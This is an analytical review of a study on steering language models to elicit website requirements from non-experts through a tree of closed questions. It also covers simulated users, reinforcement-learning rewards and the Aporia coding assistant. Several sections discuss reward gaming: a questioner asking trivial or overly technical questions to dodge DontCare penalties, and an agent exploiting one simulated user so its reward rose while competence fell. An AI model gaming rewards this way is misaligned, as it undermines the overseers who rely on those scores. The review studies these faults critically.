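The session about the university website shows how much of a document can come from the model. The participant ranked the site's objectives, with quick access to information first, and answered questions about what makes an institution look trustworthy and how to organise the content. The resulting document also required a single login for all the university's systems, backups at least every 24 hours, and protection supplied by the security company Imperva. None of the printed questions covered these requirements. Regular backups are sensible, and a non-expert benefits from not having to ask for them. But choosing a commercial supplier is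 a spending decision that a university would normally make itself. The printed parts of the document do not mark which requirements came from the participant and which from the model, so a reviewer would have to treat them alike.

The rule against reopening finished nodes guarantees progress, since a loop that could revise its own earlier results might never end, and it spares people from answering the same question twice. But it also limits the user, because a later decision can give them reason to change an earlier one. If the owner of the news site reaches the business-model node and decides to rely on advertising, the site will need a large readership. Putting lawyers and academics first may then be a mistake, but the model that revises the tree has instructions not to change product positioning.

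*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested a system that works out what picture a user wants by offering visual choices. Most comments on the choices were favourable, but a few participants wanted to undo or skip a question, and a small number felt constrained because none of the options matched what they had in mind.

### Why small answers should give more control

Zhou and colleagues describe the method as amplifying weak supervision, meaning that limited feedback from a non-expert should have a large and accurate effect on the result. They give three reasons.

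One is that choosing or ranking demands less of people than writing out requirements. They cite a post by Ansh Radhakrishnan, *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), but it is weak support because it mentions the hope that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, and does not compare rankings with written requirements.

*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) tested two ways of finding out which of several possible programs a user wants. Participants either typed the output the program should give for a certain input or picked an answer from several options. They were 38% more accurate and slightly faster with the options. Much of the difference probably came from the trouble of typing out tables, though, which is unlike describing a website in ordinary sentences. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* compared visual choices with writing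 a single prompt and found no significant difference in how demanding people considered them, although some participants said the choices saved them from having to describe everything in words. A single choice may well be easier than a written description, but a user of the tree makes many choices.

Another reason is that the answers accumulate. Each one shapes the questions and the tree that follow, so a single decision about readers can affect the site's content, its income and the layout of its front page. The person also only ever has to think about one part at a time. Zhou and colleagues say that iterated amplification and the book-summary experiment inspired this design, but the resemblance is partial. Both of those trained a model on the results, whereas the website tree as described so far changes no model: the questioner knows more about the user at the end than at the start but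 is no more capable. (The researchers also trained a questioner in separate experiments.)

They also argue that the tree can grow to any depth, so the method can handle more complex projects for as long as the person has patience. But their instruction to keep the revised plan at about its original complexity works against this. In practice, the first tree largely fixes the length of the interview, and a larger project would need a larger tree from the start. Patience is also a tighter limit than they suggest, because if every node divides into three, two more levels turn ten leaves into ninety.

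### How early mistakes can grow

The accumulation that gives one answer so much influence also spreads its errors. Zhou and colleagues warn that the method may amplify early misunderstandings or biases in what the user wants, so that the system settles on a wrong goal "in a stable but undesirable way". This is plausible because the questioner adapts later questions to earlier answers, so a misunderstood user sees options that suit the misunderstanding. The model that revises the tree may also delete the branch where the mistake would have come to light, and finished nodes stay closed. By the end, many answers may agree because they depend on the same early one, so the document will look coherent.

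*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gives some idea of how serious this could be. It simulated ordinary conversations in which users revealed their requirements to a language model gradually. On mathematics and programming tasks, models did worse when they attempted a full answer early, probably because the attempt contained assumptions that conflicted with what the user said later. This favours the tree, which delays the document until the questions are over. But each node's summary is itself a small early answer that the system treats as settled.

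*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) concludes from several such studies that models may rely too heavily on earlier turns, including wrong ones, and that going back over the conversation may help. It describes Loci, a method that uses signs of failure to estimate which past updates were wrong and repairs only those. A similar method could let the questioner reopen a single node when a later answer contradicts it, without repeating the whole interview. But this method would need a sign that something had gone wrong, and a user choosing from plausible options may never give one.

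Zhou and colleagues say that the method is not intended for safety-critical work, which requires stronger guarantees and expert oversight. A newspaper can correct a poorly chosen slogan after its site goes live, but the designers of a hospital's prescription system would need an expert to check whether any questions had been missed.

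## How the tree of choices compared with prompting and conversation

Zhou and colleagues compared the tree with two quicker ways to get a requirements document, which were sending one short request to a coding tool and discussing the website with a model in ordinary conversation. The tree scored highest overall with all three models they tested, but its lead over the better alternative ranged from 33% down to 3.5%. Some of the published averages also do not match the detailed scores behind them.

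### How the test worked

The researchers built 37 test cases from real websites. They collected the elements of each site's pages and used a language model with web search to find public information about what the site does. Language models then turned this material into a requirements document that left out low-level technical details and served as the hidden goal. Each case also had a short request that a non-expert might send, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".

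The simulated user was DeepSeek-R1, a language model instructed to act as an entrepreneur who cannot write code and understands technology at about a high-school level. It could see the whole hidden document, but it had to answer only the question asked, without explanation, and reply DontCare if the document did not cover it. The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because GPT-5 and Claude did not reply DontCare or DontKnow in this role.

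For the one-shot baseline, the researchers sent the short request to a coding tool (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI). The tool wrote a document without asking any questions, because the researchers could not simulate a conversation inside it. People can normally reply with corrections, so this baseline represents someone who sends one message and accepts the result. For the conversation baseline, a model talked freely with the simulated user over several turns and then wrote the document.

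The alignment score is the share of the hidden document's requirements that the new document satisfies. If there are m requirements, and s is 1 for each one that the new document satisfies and 0 for each one that it does not, then:

alignment score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) ÷ m

A language model extracted the requirements from each hidden document, and another model, Qwen3-235B, did the marking. Its instructions differed slightly from the formula by allowing half a mark for a requirement that a document mentioned but described insufficiently. The paper lists the marks for nine requirements in a case about a tool for monitoring website speed. Four got full marks, three got half and two got nothing, for a score of 5.5 out of 9, or 0.61. Without half marks, the score would be 0.44.

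### The overall scores and the 54% figure

| Model | One request | Conversation | Tree | Tree's gain over one request | Tree's gain over conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 39% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 3.5% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 19% | 54% |

The paper's abstract reports a 54% improvement in alignment, which is the tree's gain over conversation with Gemini. Conversation satisfied 36% of the requirements, and the tree satisfied about 20 percentage points more. But Gemini's conversation score was the lowest of the nine. A single request to Gemini's coding tool satisfied 46.4% without the user answering any questions, and the tree's gain over that is 19%.

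With Claude, the gain over the coding tool is about two requirements in a hundred. That is a small improvement for a long interview, and with 37 cases and no published margin of error, it could be due to chance.

The detailed scores support the tree more strongly than the headline result does. Each document has five separately scored parts, giving 30 comparisons between the tree and an alternative, and the tree scored higher in 27 of them. In the other three, both alternatives scored higher on the product overview with Gemini, and Claude Code scored slightly higher on user experience design with Claude.

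The abstract also describes the documents as "expert-level", which the test does not establish. A full sandwich test would compare the system's results when a non-expert directs it with its results when an expert does. The study gives no score for an expert using the system, and the best average score was about two-thirds of full marks.

With Claude and Gemini, conversation scored lower than asking the user nothing. This is surprising, since a conversation should give the model more information. Bowman and colleagues found that real people who answered difficult questions by chatting with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or the people alone. The tasks were very different, but the simulated user's instructions may also have contributed to the low scores. A real person who is asked "What should the site do?" can mention several things at once. If the simulated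 user followed the same rules in the conversation as in the tree, it gave short answers and volunteered nothing, which suits closed questions much better than open ones. The coding tools may also write fuller documents than a chat model does.

### Averages that do not fit the detailed scores

With GPT-5, conversation beat Codex by at least 0.033 in every part of the document, but its overall score is only 0.022 higher. Zhou and colleagues define the overall score as the share of requirements satisfied across all five parts, so parts with more requirements count for more. Both methods faced the same requirements, so the weights should be the same for both. If they are, the overall lead can't be smaller than the smallest lead in any part. The researchers might have averaged the cases in a way that let the weights vary between websites. Even then, conversation would need to have done unusually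 badly wherever a part had many requirements to produce such a small overall lead.

A plain average of the five parts gives a different picture:

| Model | One request | Conversation | Tree | Tree's gain over conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.483 | 0.569 | 0.670 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.598 | 0.555 | 0.618 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.403 | 0.528 | 31% |

Five of the nine published overall scores are within 0.003 of these plain averages. The other four, the three conversation scores and Gemini's tree score, differ by more. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the tree looks better in the published scores than in the plain averages.

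The 54% gain for Gemini has the same problem. No set of weights reproduces both published scores, because any set that gives the tree 0.554 gives conversation at least 0.392, and the published figure is 0.359. With 0.392, the gain would be 41%. With plain averages, it is 31%, which is still substantial.

The abstract of *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, in the conference programme, repeats the 54% and mentions no correction.

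### Closed questions without the tree

The researchers added the method's components to the conversation baseline one at a time to find out which helped. They used GPT-5 and scored only the first two parts of the document.

| Version | Product overview | Core functions |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 0.671 | 0.576 |
| Closed questions, no tree | 0.710 | 0.623 |
| Closed questions and a tree, revised by the smaller model o4-mini | 0.745 | 0.740 |
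| Full system | 0.721 | 0.764 |

Closed questions alone raised the product overview score by 0.039 and the core functions score by 0.047. The tree raised them by another 0.035 and 0.117, respectively. The paper reports the gains for core functions as 4.7% and 11.7%, but these are percentage points. The relative gains are about 8% and 19%.

The choice of model for revising the tree made little difference. The smaller model did better on the product overview and slightly worse on the core functions. This suggests that keeping a list of topics and a record of the answers matters more than using a very capable model to maintain them, and so such a system could be built more cheaply.

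The evidence for closed questions is less certain because it depends on one digit. Free conversation scores 0.576 on core functions in this comparison, but 0.676 in the main results for GPT-5. If 0.676 is right, closed questions without a tree made the core functions worse. The two baseline figures here, 0.671 and 0.576, also match Claude's conversation row in the main results, so someone may have copied the wrong row, or the main results may contain a typing error. Changing 0.676 to 0.576 would not correct GPT-5's overall score, since the plain average would still be 0.549.

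The researchers did not test the tree without the user. They could have had the questioner fill in the answers it rated most likely, then scored the resulting document. The model supplies much of each document itself, as the worked examples showed, so without this comparison it is hard to tell how much of the tree's advantage comes from the user's answers and how much from making a model work through the website one topic at a time.

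### From documents to finished websites

To test whether better documents led to better websites, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 build sites from the one-shot documents and from the tree's documents. One printed example needed a way for companies to ask about business services, and another needed a donation system that publicly recognised contributors. In both cases, only the site built from the tree's document had the feature.

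| Judge | Sites from one-shot documents | Sites from the tree's documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.338 | 0.656 | 0.319 |
| People | 0.453 | 0.520 | 0.067 |

Both the human judges and the model judge preferred the tree's sites, but the improvement in the human scores was only about a fifth as large. The model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had built both sets of sites, so a general preference for its own work would not explain the gap. The people scored only sites that the researchers could get running, so they may have seen a different selection. The model also worked inside a coding tool, where it could probably read the code and credit features that a visitor could not find or that did not work.

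The scores people gave are closer to what a website owner would care about. The tree's documents led to a relative gain of about 15% in those scores. The study does not compare these websites with any built after a conversation.

### One person and ten websites

The researchers also hired one non-expert, who used the system with GPT-5 on ten cases. After every three nodes, the researchers generated a document from the answers so far and scored it. The scores rose as the interview went on, as they had with the simulated user, and the participant said the system allowed detailed and in-depth control.

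This shows that a person can complete the process and find it worthwhile. The participant used only the tree, so we can't tell whether it works better for people than conversation does. The rising scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they should rise even if the answers contain little information. The system covers one branch at a time, so an early document lacks whole sections that are filled in as the interview reaches them.

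The earlier example of the tool for monitoring website speed shows how little a person may need to say. The questioner's first three questions contained terms such as "Time to first byte (TTFB)", and the participant replied, "Don't understand." The simpler questions that followed each had one recommended option:

| Question | Recommended option | Participant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| When should the tool send alerts? | A balance between early warnings and too many warnings | Recommended |
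| What counts as slow? | "Not sure": the system chooses the measurements | Recommended |
| Which places should it cover? | Mainland China, plus mobile and weak networks | Basic global coverage |

The participant's third answer went against the recommendation, so they were not accepting everything automatically. But a person can choose "recommended" because they understood the choice and agreed, or because they wanted to get to the next question. These reasons cannot be told apart in the question about slowness, because one option covers both being unsure and accepting the recommendation.

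The one independent choice also had a limited effect. The printed part of the final document includes settings for weak networks and a notice about complying with Chinese rules, which both resemble the option the participant did not choose. They did not come from the preference for basic global coverage, though other answers may have led to them. The document also lacked two things in the hidden goal that none of the printed questions covered: a way for other programs to connect to the tool and a command-line version for technical staff.

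Researchers could measure how strongly recommendations influence people by showing many users the same question and varying which option is labelled as recommended. If the answers follow the label, the model is making the decision. This test needs real users, because the simulated user is instructed to answer DontKnow when something is too technical, whereas the real participant took the recommendation. A simpler improvement would be to mark accepted recommendations in the record, so that the website's owner could review them later with someone who knows the subject.

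### What the alignment score rewards

The tree's five main branches have the same headings as the five parts of the hidden document, and the judge marks those parts separately. The tree therefore starts with the outline of the answer. It is unclear from the study's description of the baselines whether the coding tools or the conversation had the same outline. If they did not, a conversation could end without reaching business rules and lose most of the marks for that part.

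Using a standard outline is a sensible way to plan a website, so this advantage is not unfair in itself. But if the outline accounts for most of the gain, a user could get much the same benefit by pasting five headings into an ordinary prompt. The comparison that added components one at a time can't show how much of the gain came from the outline, because it left out the last three parts of the document, where an outline would probably help most.

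The score also measures only whether the document includes what the user wants, not how much it includes that the user does not want. The judge gives a full mark when a document explicitly mentions a requirement and deducts nothing for additions. In the earlier shop example, the user chose Alipay and the document listed five ways to pay. If the hidden document required only Alipay, a document listing all five would get the same full mark as one listing Alipay alone. This favors methods that produce long documents, even when a person would have to pay for features they never requested. A second score, for the share of the new document's features that the hidden document supports, would reveal these additions.

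Zhou and colleagues had three language models mark the same 80 documents or parts of documents, and each pair agreed at a rate between 0.874 and 0.901. Human annotators who examined the lists of requirements considered only 0.5% of them unreasonable. These results suggest that the marking is consistent and the requirements make sense, but they do not show whether a person would give the same marks, and the finished websites are a reason to doubt it.

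Each hidden goal describes a successful website that already exists, which makes it an unusual picture of what someone wants. For example, one request is for a site where people without technical skills can find attractive website templates. Its hidden document describes a catalogue of more than 300 templates, with filters for particular page-building programs such as Elementor. A non-expert is unlikely to have wanted those filters before the interview began. The test therefore partly measures how well a method reconstructs a typical site of a certain kind, and language models already contain a lot of information about typical sites.

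### How closely simulated users resemble people

The researchers checked the simulated user on 272 samples. Human annotators read a hidden document and an unfinished dialogue, then gave the next answer. The annotators agreed with each other at a rate of 0.722, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them at 0.677, which looks nearly as good.

However, the two figures are not comparable, because the researchers scored DeepSeek-R1 only on the questions where the annotators agreed, which were presumably the easier ones. Any annotator would have scored 1 on those questions, while the simulated user gave a different answer about one time in three. The check also covered one answer at a time, so it does not show whether mistakes cancel out or accumulate over a whole interview.

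Other studies have compared simulated users with people over complete conversations. Two of them used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent helps a simulated customer with requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind the website study), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people on 165 tasks. The researchers then scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched these people in behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

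The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to provide all their information early, showed little real uncertainty, and adjusted without objecting when the agent made a mistake, whereas people objected. This raised the agents' success rates above those with human users. The simulators also rated the agents higher than people did, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators.

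Some of these faults would matter less for the tree. DeepSeek-V3.1, from the same company as the website study's simulator, had the highest overall score and was weakest in communication style, which hardly matters when the answer is a letter. Excessive cooperation matters more, because the tree depends on someone answering many questions with equal care and objecting when the options are wrong. A person may be tired by the fifteenth topic and start accepting recommendations.

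In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users can make an agent seem either more or less successful than it is with real people. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did 18 of the τ-bench shopping tasks. On moderately difficult tasks, the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users but 39% of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. Some of this pattern is expected because the researchers sorted the tasks by the simulated results, and extreme results usually become less extreme when someone repeats a test. Averaged over all levels of difficulty, the simulated and real success rates differed by 15 percentage points for American participants. The difference was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English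 and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a system tested only on simulated users may work less well for some people than its developers expect.

Results can also depend on the choice of simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the same agent and changed only the model that played the customer, the success rate varied from 67% to 76%. Success at a shopping task is different from an alignment score, but nine points is large compared with the tree's two-point lead over Claude Code. That lead is especially sensitive to the simulator because Claude Code never interacted with the simulated user, so a more or less helpful one would have changed only the tree's score.

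Better agreement with people's answers would not fully resolve this. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) concludes that a simulator can score well on existing checks, including those for resemblance to people, without giving useful feedback about an agent. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing number of studies in which models playing users were more predictable and orderly than people.

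Even the people in the customer-service studies and the participant in the website trial were acting out goals that researchers had given them. Like the simulated users, they could look up these goals.

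## Training the questioner on users' answers

In the comparisons so far, the questioner was a general-purpose model following a written prompt. Zhou and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as the questioner. When feedback for this kind of training comes from people, they usually rate finished outputs, which non-experts can't do well for software plans. But users reply DontCare as part of a normal interview, so collecting these replies takes no extra work from them. If a questioner could learn from these replies alone, it could keep improving as people used it, without any experts.

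The researchers first fine-tuned the questioner on 700 examples, and this version is the baseline for the results below. The questioner then interviewed simulated users about the first two parts of the requirements document, the product overview and the core functions. The researchers used these interviews to train only the questioner, not o4-mini, which revised the tree, or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the documents.

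### The three rewards

The user reward at a node is minus the share of replies there that were DontCare. One DontCare in four replies gives a reward of −0.25, and the highest possible reward is 0.

The other two rewards require the hidden goal, so the researchers call them expert rewards. The outcome reward is the alignment score of the final document. It comes only at the end of the interview and doesn't show which conversations helped. The progressive reward therefore scores each node separately. A language model compares the node's summary with the earlier ones and gives 1 if it improved coverage of the hidden requirements and 0 otherwise.

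For an interview with n nodes, the combined reward is:

reward = (sum of the user and progressive rewards at every node) ÷ n + 0.5 × outcome reward

Suppose an interview about a news site has three nodes:

| Node | Replies | DontCare replies | User reward | Progressive reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product positioning | 4 | 1 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Content creation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
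| Content review | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The sums average 0.42. If the final document satisfies 60% of the hidden requirements, the outcome reward adds 0.30, for a total of 0.72.

The final document has less influence than one might expect from the formula. Satisfying 70% of the requirements instead of 60% would add only 0.05, while a progressive reward of 1 at the third node would add 0.33. Even with ten nodes, one such reward adds the same amount as a 20-percentage-point increase in alignment.

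### Comparing attempts at the same request

A reward of 0.72 means little alone, because some requests are easier than others. The questioner therefore makes four attempts at each request, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the four. If the rewards are 0.72, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.53, the average is 0.60. Training makes the questions in the first attempt more likely and those in the last two less likely, and barely changes the likelihood of those in the second.

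This is a variant of a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Standard GRPO divides each difference by the spread of scores within the group. With only four attempts, the scores may be almost identical, and dividing by a tiny spread would turn trivial differences into large corrections. Zhou and colleagues instead rescale the differences across all the requests in a training batch.

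The combined formula gives the whole interview a single score. A high score therefore reinforces every question in the interview, including pointless ones, and the model needs many interviews to learn which questions helped.

### What improved

The researchers tested the trained questioners on all five parts of the document, with the same supporting models as in training and then with GPT-5 in both supporting roles. The scores are average alignment scores:

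| Training | o4-mini revises the tree, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes | GPT-5 does both |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.532 | 0.616 |
| User reward only | 0.536 | 0.629 |
| User and outcome rewards | 0.532 | 0.655 |
| All three rewards | 0.559 | 0.659 |

Another table in the same paper gives the first baseline as 0.527, but the scores for the five parts average 0.532.

Training with all three rewards improved every part of the document in both configurations. This is the strongest evidence that the training worked, because three of the parts were not used in it. The trained model also came close to the 0.670 that GPT-5 scored as its own questioner, so a much smaller model may be good enough for interviews. However, the supporting models mattered more than the training. Switching to GPT-5 for both supporting roles raised the baseline by 0.084, about three times the gain from the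 full training in the original configuration.

In the original configuration, the user reward alone raised the scores for the two trained parts by 0.022 and 0.036 but lowered the scores for two of the three untrained parts. Non-functional requirements fell from 0.539 to 0.522 and business rules from 0.524 to 0.496, while user experience design rose by 0.007. The average for the untrained parts fell from 0.500 to 0.487. Zhou and colleagues write that both the user reward and the combined reward improved the untrained parts, which is true on average with GPT-5 but not for the user reward in the original configuration.

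It is also unclear which expert reward helped. In the original configuration, adding the outcome reward cancelled the small gain from the user reward, and the progressive reward accounted for all the final improvement. With GPT-5, the outcome reward added 0.026 and the progressive reward added almost nothing. The researchers conclude that each reward helps separately, but they did not train a model on either expert reward alone.

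The questioner also asked fewer questions as training continued, both per node and over the whole interview. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, which is reasonable for the version with all three rewards because its documents also improved.

### Are users' replies enough?

Zhou and colleagues found that as training reduced the share of DontCare replies from a simulated user, the alignment score for the two trained parts rose. Over the whole document, the gain was 0.004 in one configuration and 0.013 in the other, reported without a margin of error. Chance could explain gains this small if the researchers used the same test cases to choose the best-performing version of each trained model and to evaluate it. These results are narrower than the paper's conclusion that feedback from non-experts during the interview is enough to improve a stronger model.

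The feedback also contained more information than a non-expert could normally provide. No expert scored the result during training, but every reply depended on a detailed specification, the hidden document. As in the earlier tests, the simulated user had to reply DontCare to anything outside that document, so DontCare meant "this is not in the document". The alignment score later measured how much of the same document the questioner recovered.

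Real users may instead reply DontCare because they are tired, don't see why a question matters, or trust the model to decide. Training on those replies could teach the questioner to skip topics that users later regret leaving out. We can therefore only infer that the method works with real replies, even though the training simulator agreed with people's individual answers slightly more often than the testing simulator did.

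### How a questioner could exploit the user reward

A questioner can avoid DontCare without learning anything useful. It could ask whether a news site should work on phones, which almost any owner would answer and any competent developer would assume. It could also ask questions that are too technical, because DontKnow replies are not penalized. Because the reward is a share of replies, the questioner can ask one safe question at each node and move on without lowering its reward.

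The reward also discourages some useful questions. If an owner replies DontCare to a question about reader comments, the developer may be able to leave comments out, which could save a lot of work.

The rising scores for the trained parts suggest that the questioner did more than exploit these loopholes. But interviews were shorter and scores on two untrained parts were lower, as one would expect if it had partly learned to play safe. The published results compare scores and the number of turns, not the questions themselves, so they can't show whether it did.

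One way to find out would be to sort the questions by type before and after training. *InfoPO* (2026) describes such a check for a different reward, based on how much a user's reply changes the model's likely next action. A model might exploit that reward by repeatedly asking "Could you tell me more?", since long replies can change its next action without supplying the missing facts. The check compares generic questions with requests for specific information, such as an order number, adjusting for reply length.

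Another way is to reward usefulness directly. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model to ask about incomplete software bug reports. They note that generic questions are easy to answer but provide little guidance, while a question about a program's internal state may be useful but impossible for the user to answer, so they reward both relevance to the repair and whether the user can answer. A coding agent fixed about as many bugs with this model's questions as with GPT-5's, and the model asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The users were again simulated, and a question counted as answerable if the original bug report contained the answer.

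Agents can exploit simulated users in practice as well as in theory. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent adapted to the quirks of one simulated user, so its training reward kept rising while its competence at the task fell. Making that user's replies more random helped the agent cope with other simulated users.

### Training methods tested on real people

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind the book summaries) rewards each reply according to how the conversation goes over the next few turns with a simulated user. The reward combines success at the task with a model judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. A clarifying question can therefore be rewarded when its answer leads to a better result. An unnecessary question doesn't improve the result, but the interactivity rating could still encourage it.

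They then asked 201 people to write documents with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. The trained model also asked unnecessary questions in a separate test without people. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also failed to give a direct answer to about 28% of clear ones, up from about 10%.

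*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the user reward because it scores the effort of answering. The agent earns rewards for succeeding at the task and respecting the user's preferences. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work, such as searching the code, and it gains 0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer. This scoring closes the DontKnow loophole, and the reward for success gives the agent a reason to ask about things that matter.

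The researchers chose these amounts to prevent the agent from exploiting the reward. In preliminary tests without the bonus or penalties, it asked 4.65 questions per task, and only about half were good. With both, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good.

Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried the agents on real software problems. They gave the trained agent an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the model it started from and 3.79 for GPT-5. In 79% of sessions with the trained agent, they thought it asked about the right number of questions. But it asked them more high-effort questions than either of the other models did, and such questions had been rare in training. Some participants also found its questions too generic or too numerous. The simulated users' estimates of effort applied only partly to real people.

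*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that better questioning can transfer to people. The researchers removed details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded a model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. The reward is much like the outcome reward in the website study, and ignores how the user reacts to the questions.

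In one test, 76 people each tried to get an image generator to reproduce a photograph. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9, and their images resembled the photographs more closely. They also finished sooner, although the questions and answers were longer.

Pranav M R and colleagues also tested whether training had improved the model's questions or only its guesses. In simulations without questions, the trained model recovered 14% of the hidden details and the original 15%. When both could ask one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78% and the original 28%, so the improvement came from the interaction. The website study did not make this comparison for its trained questioner either.

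When their trained models could decide when to stop, the models usually asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details on average than with a fixed number of questions. A shorter interview can therefore mean that the questioner stopped too soon.

All of these methods used simulated users for training and real people only for testing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* shows that the choice of simulator can determine whether the training helps. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred an assistant trained with a language model playing the user to the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator had been fine-tuned on messages from real users, the figure was 58%.

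Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned their training simulator, but they did so for speed and do not say whether they used real people's answers. Researchers could test their claim directly by training one questioner on real users' DontCare replies and another on simulated ones, then comparing how well the two work with new users.

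## Programmers deciding through yes-or-no questions

Aporia is a prototype coding assistant that asks a programmer yes-or-no questions about a planned software change, records the answers, and writes tests and code from them. Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, built it because coding agents make many design decisions without the programmer noticing. They gave 14 programmers a short task and let them decide the details, which is closer to real work than the website study, where users answered according to a hidden document. Because the programmers made these decisions themselves, there was no list of correct requirements, so the researchers tested whether the programmers knew what they had built.

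### From a goal to tested code

The software in the study manages an academic conference. Authors submit papers to it, reviewers assess them, and administrators run the process. At the start, anyone who logs in can see every paper and everything stored about it. Suppose a programmer wants to limit who can see what. The work with Aporia goes as follows:

1. The programmer states the goal.
2. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about the design, five at a time.
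3. If the programmer is unsure about a question, a detail view gives arguments for both answers and points to the relevant code.
4. Each answer becomes an entry in the Decision Bank, a list that the programmer can edit. The programmer can also add decisions that no question raised.
5. Aporia writes a test suite for each decision, which is a set of small programs that check whether the software behaves as decided.
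6. Aporia writes the code, and the tests help check it.

Aporia might ask whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. This reminds the programmer that the conference uses double-blind review, in which neither side knows who the other is, so the software should also hide authors' names from reviewers. The question is useful mainly for this reminder, and the programmer can record the second decision without waiting for Aporia to ask about it.

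Kasibatla and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because recognising a good idea is easier than recalling one and putting it into words. Five participants said this format let them quickly approve decisions that matched their own thinking. The format works less well when the answer is no. If a programmer doesn't want to rank reviewers by how busy they are, for example, the agent still has to find out how to rank them, or guess.

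### Aporia against Claude Code

Each participant did one task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6. One task was to control access to papers, as described above. The other was to give administrators a ranked list of suitable reviewers in place of a box where they typed a reviewer's name. Participants had 25 minutes for each task, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks and assistants. All the participants knew Python well and used AI coding agents at least a few times a week, and six were professional software engineers.

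Participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in reply to questions with Aporia as with Claude Code, mostly because Aporia asks questions constantly and Claude Code asked them only occasionally. Including the decisions that participants volunteered gives a more informative figure of 2.99 times as many with Aporia.

Even this figure depends on what counts as one decision. The researchers counted each answer to Aporia as one. They divided participants' messages to Claude Code by hand into decisions of about the same size, and acknowledge that this was partly subjective. A participant who writes "unrelated users can see nothing" has decided that those users can't see the paper, its status, its authors, its reviewers or its reviews. Aporia might need several questions to establish the same thing.

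The participants' comments are better evidence that the questions raised new issues. Nine of the 14 said that Aporia brought up considerations they had not thought of, and one estimated that without the questions they would have missed at least five of their decisions. Another was a skilled programmer but a non-expert on this task, because they had never used a conference system. They assumed that administrators reviewed the papers, then realised after thinking about it that anyone could be a reviewer and that administration was a separate role.

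### Whether people knew what they had built

After each task, participants described the rules their software followed, without access to the code or the running application. The researchers divided each description into single policies, such as whether reviewers can see authors' names, and compared these with the submitted code. One participant's description of the access rules looked like this, with brackets where the code did something the participant had not described:

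| Information | Administrators | Authors | Reviewers | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (code: yes) |
| Status | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned (code: yes) | No |
| Authors' names | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewers' names | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned (code: yes) | No |
| Reviews | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Of the 18 policies this participant described, 17 matched the code. The exception was serious, because people with no connection to a paper could still open it.

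Participants made three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, but they described about the same number of the software's policies, averaging 10.9 with Aporia and 10.4 with Claude Code. Their descriptions were more accurate with Aporia. On average, 4.7% of the policies they described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code.

Those averages differ by 61%, while the paper reports that conflicts were 79% less likely with Aporia. The 79% figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the task and the order, and its 95% interval is 45% to 92%. That interval is probably too narrow, because one person's misunderstanding can produce several conflicts and the model has no term for the individual participant. The counts are also small. If the averages reflect the totals, all participants together had about 7 conflicts with Aporia and 18 with Claude Code.

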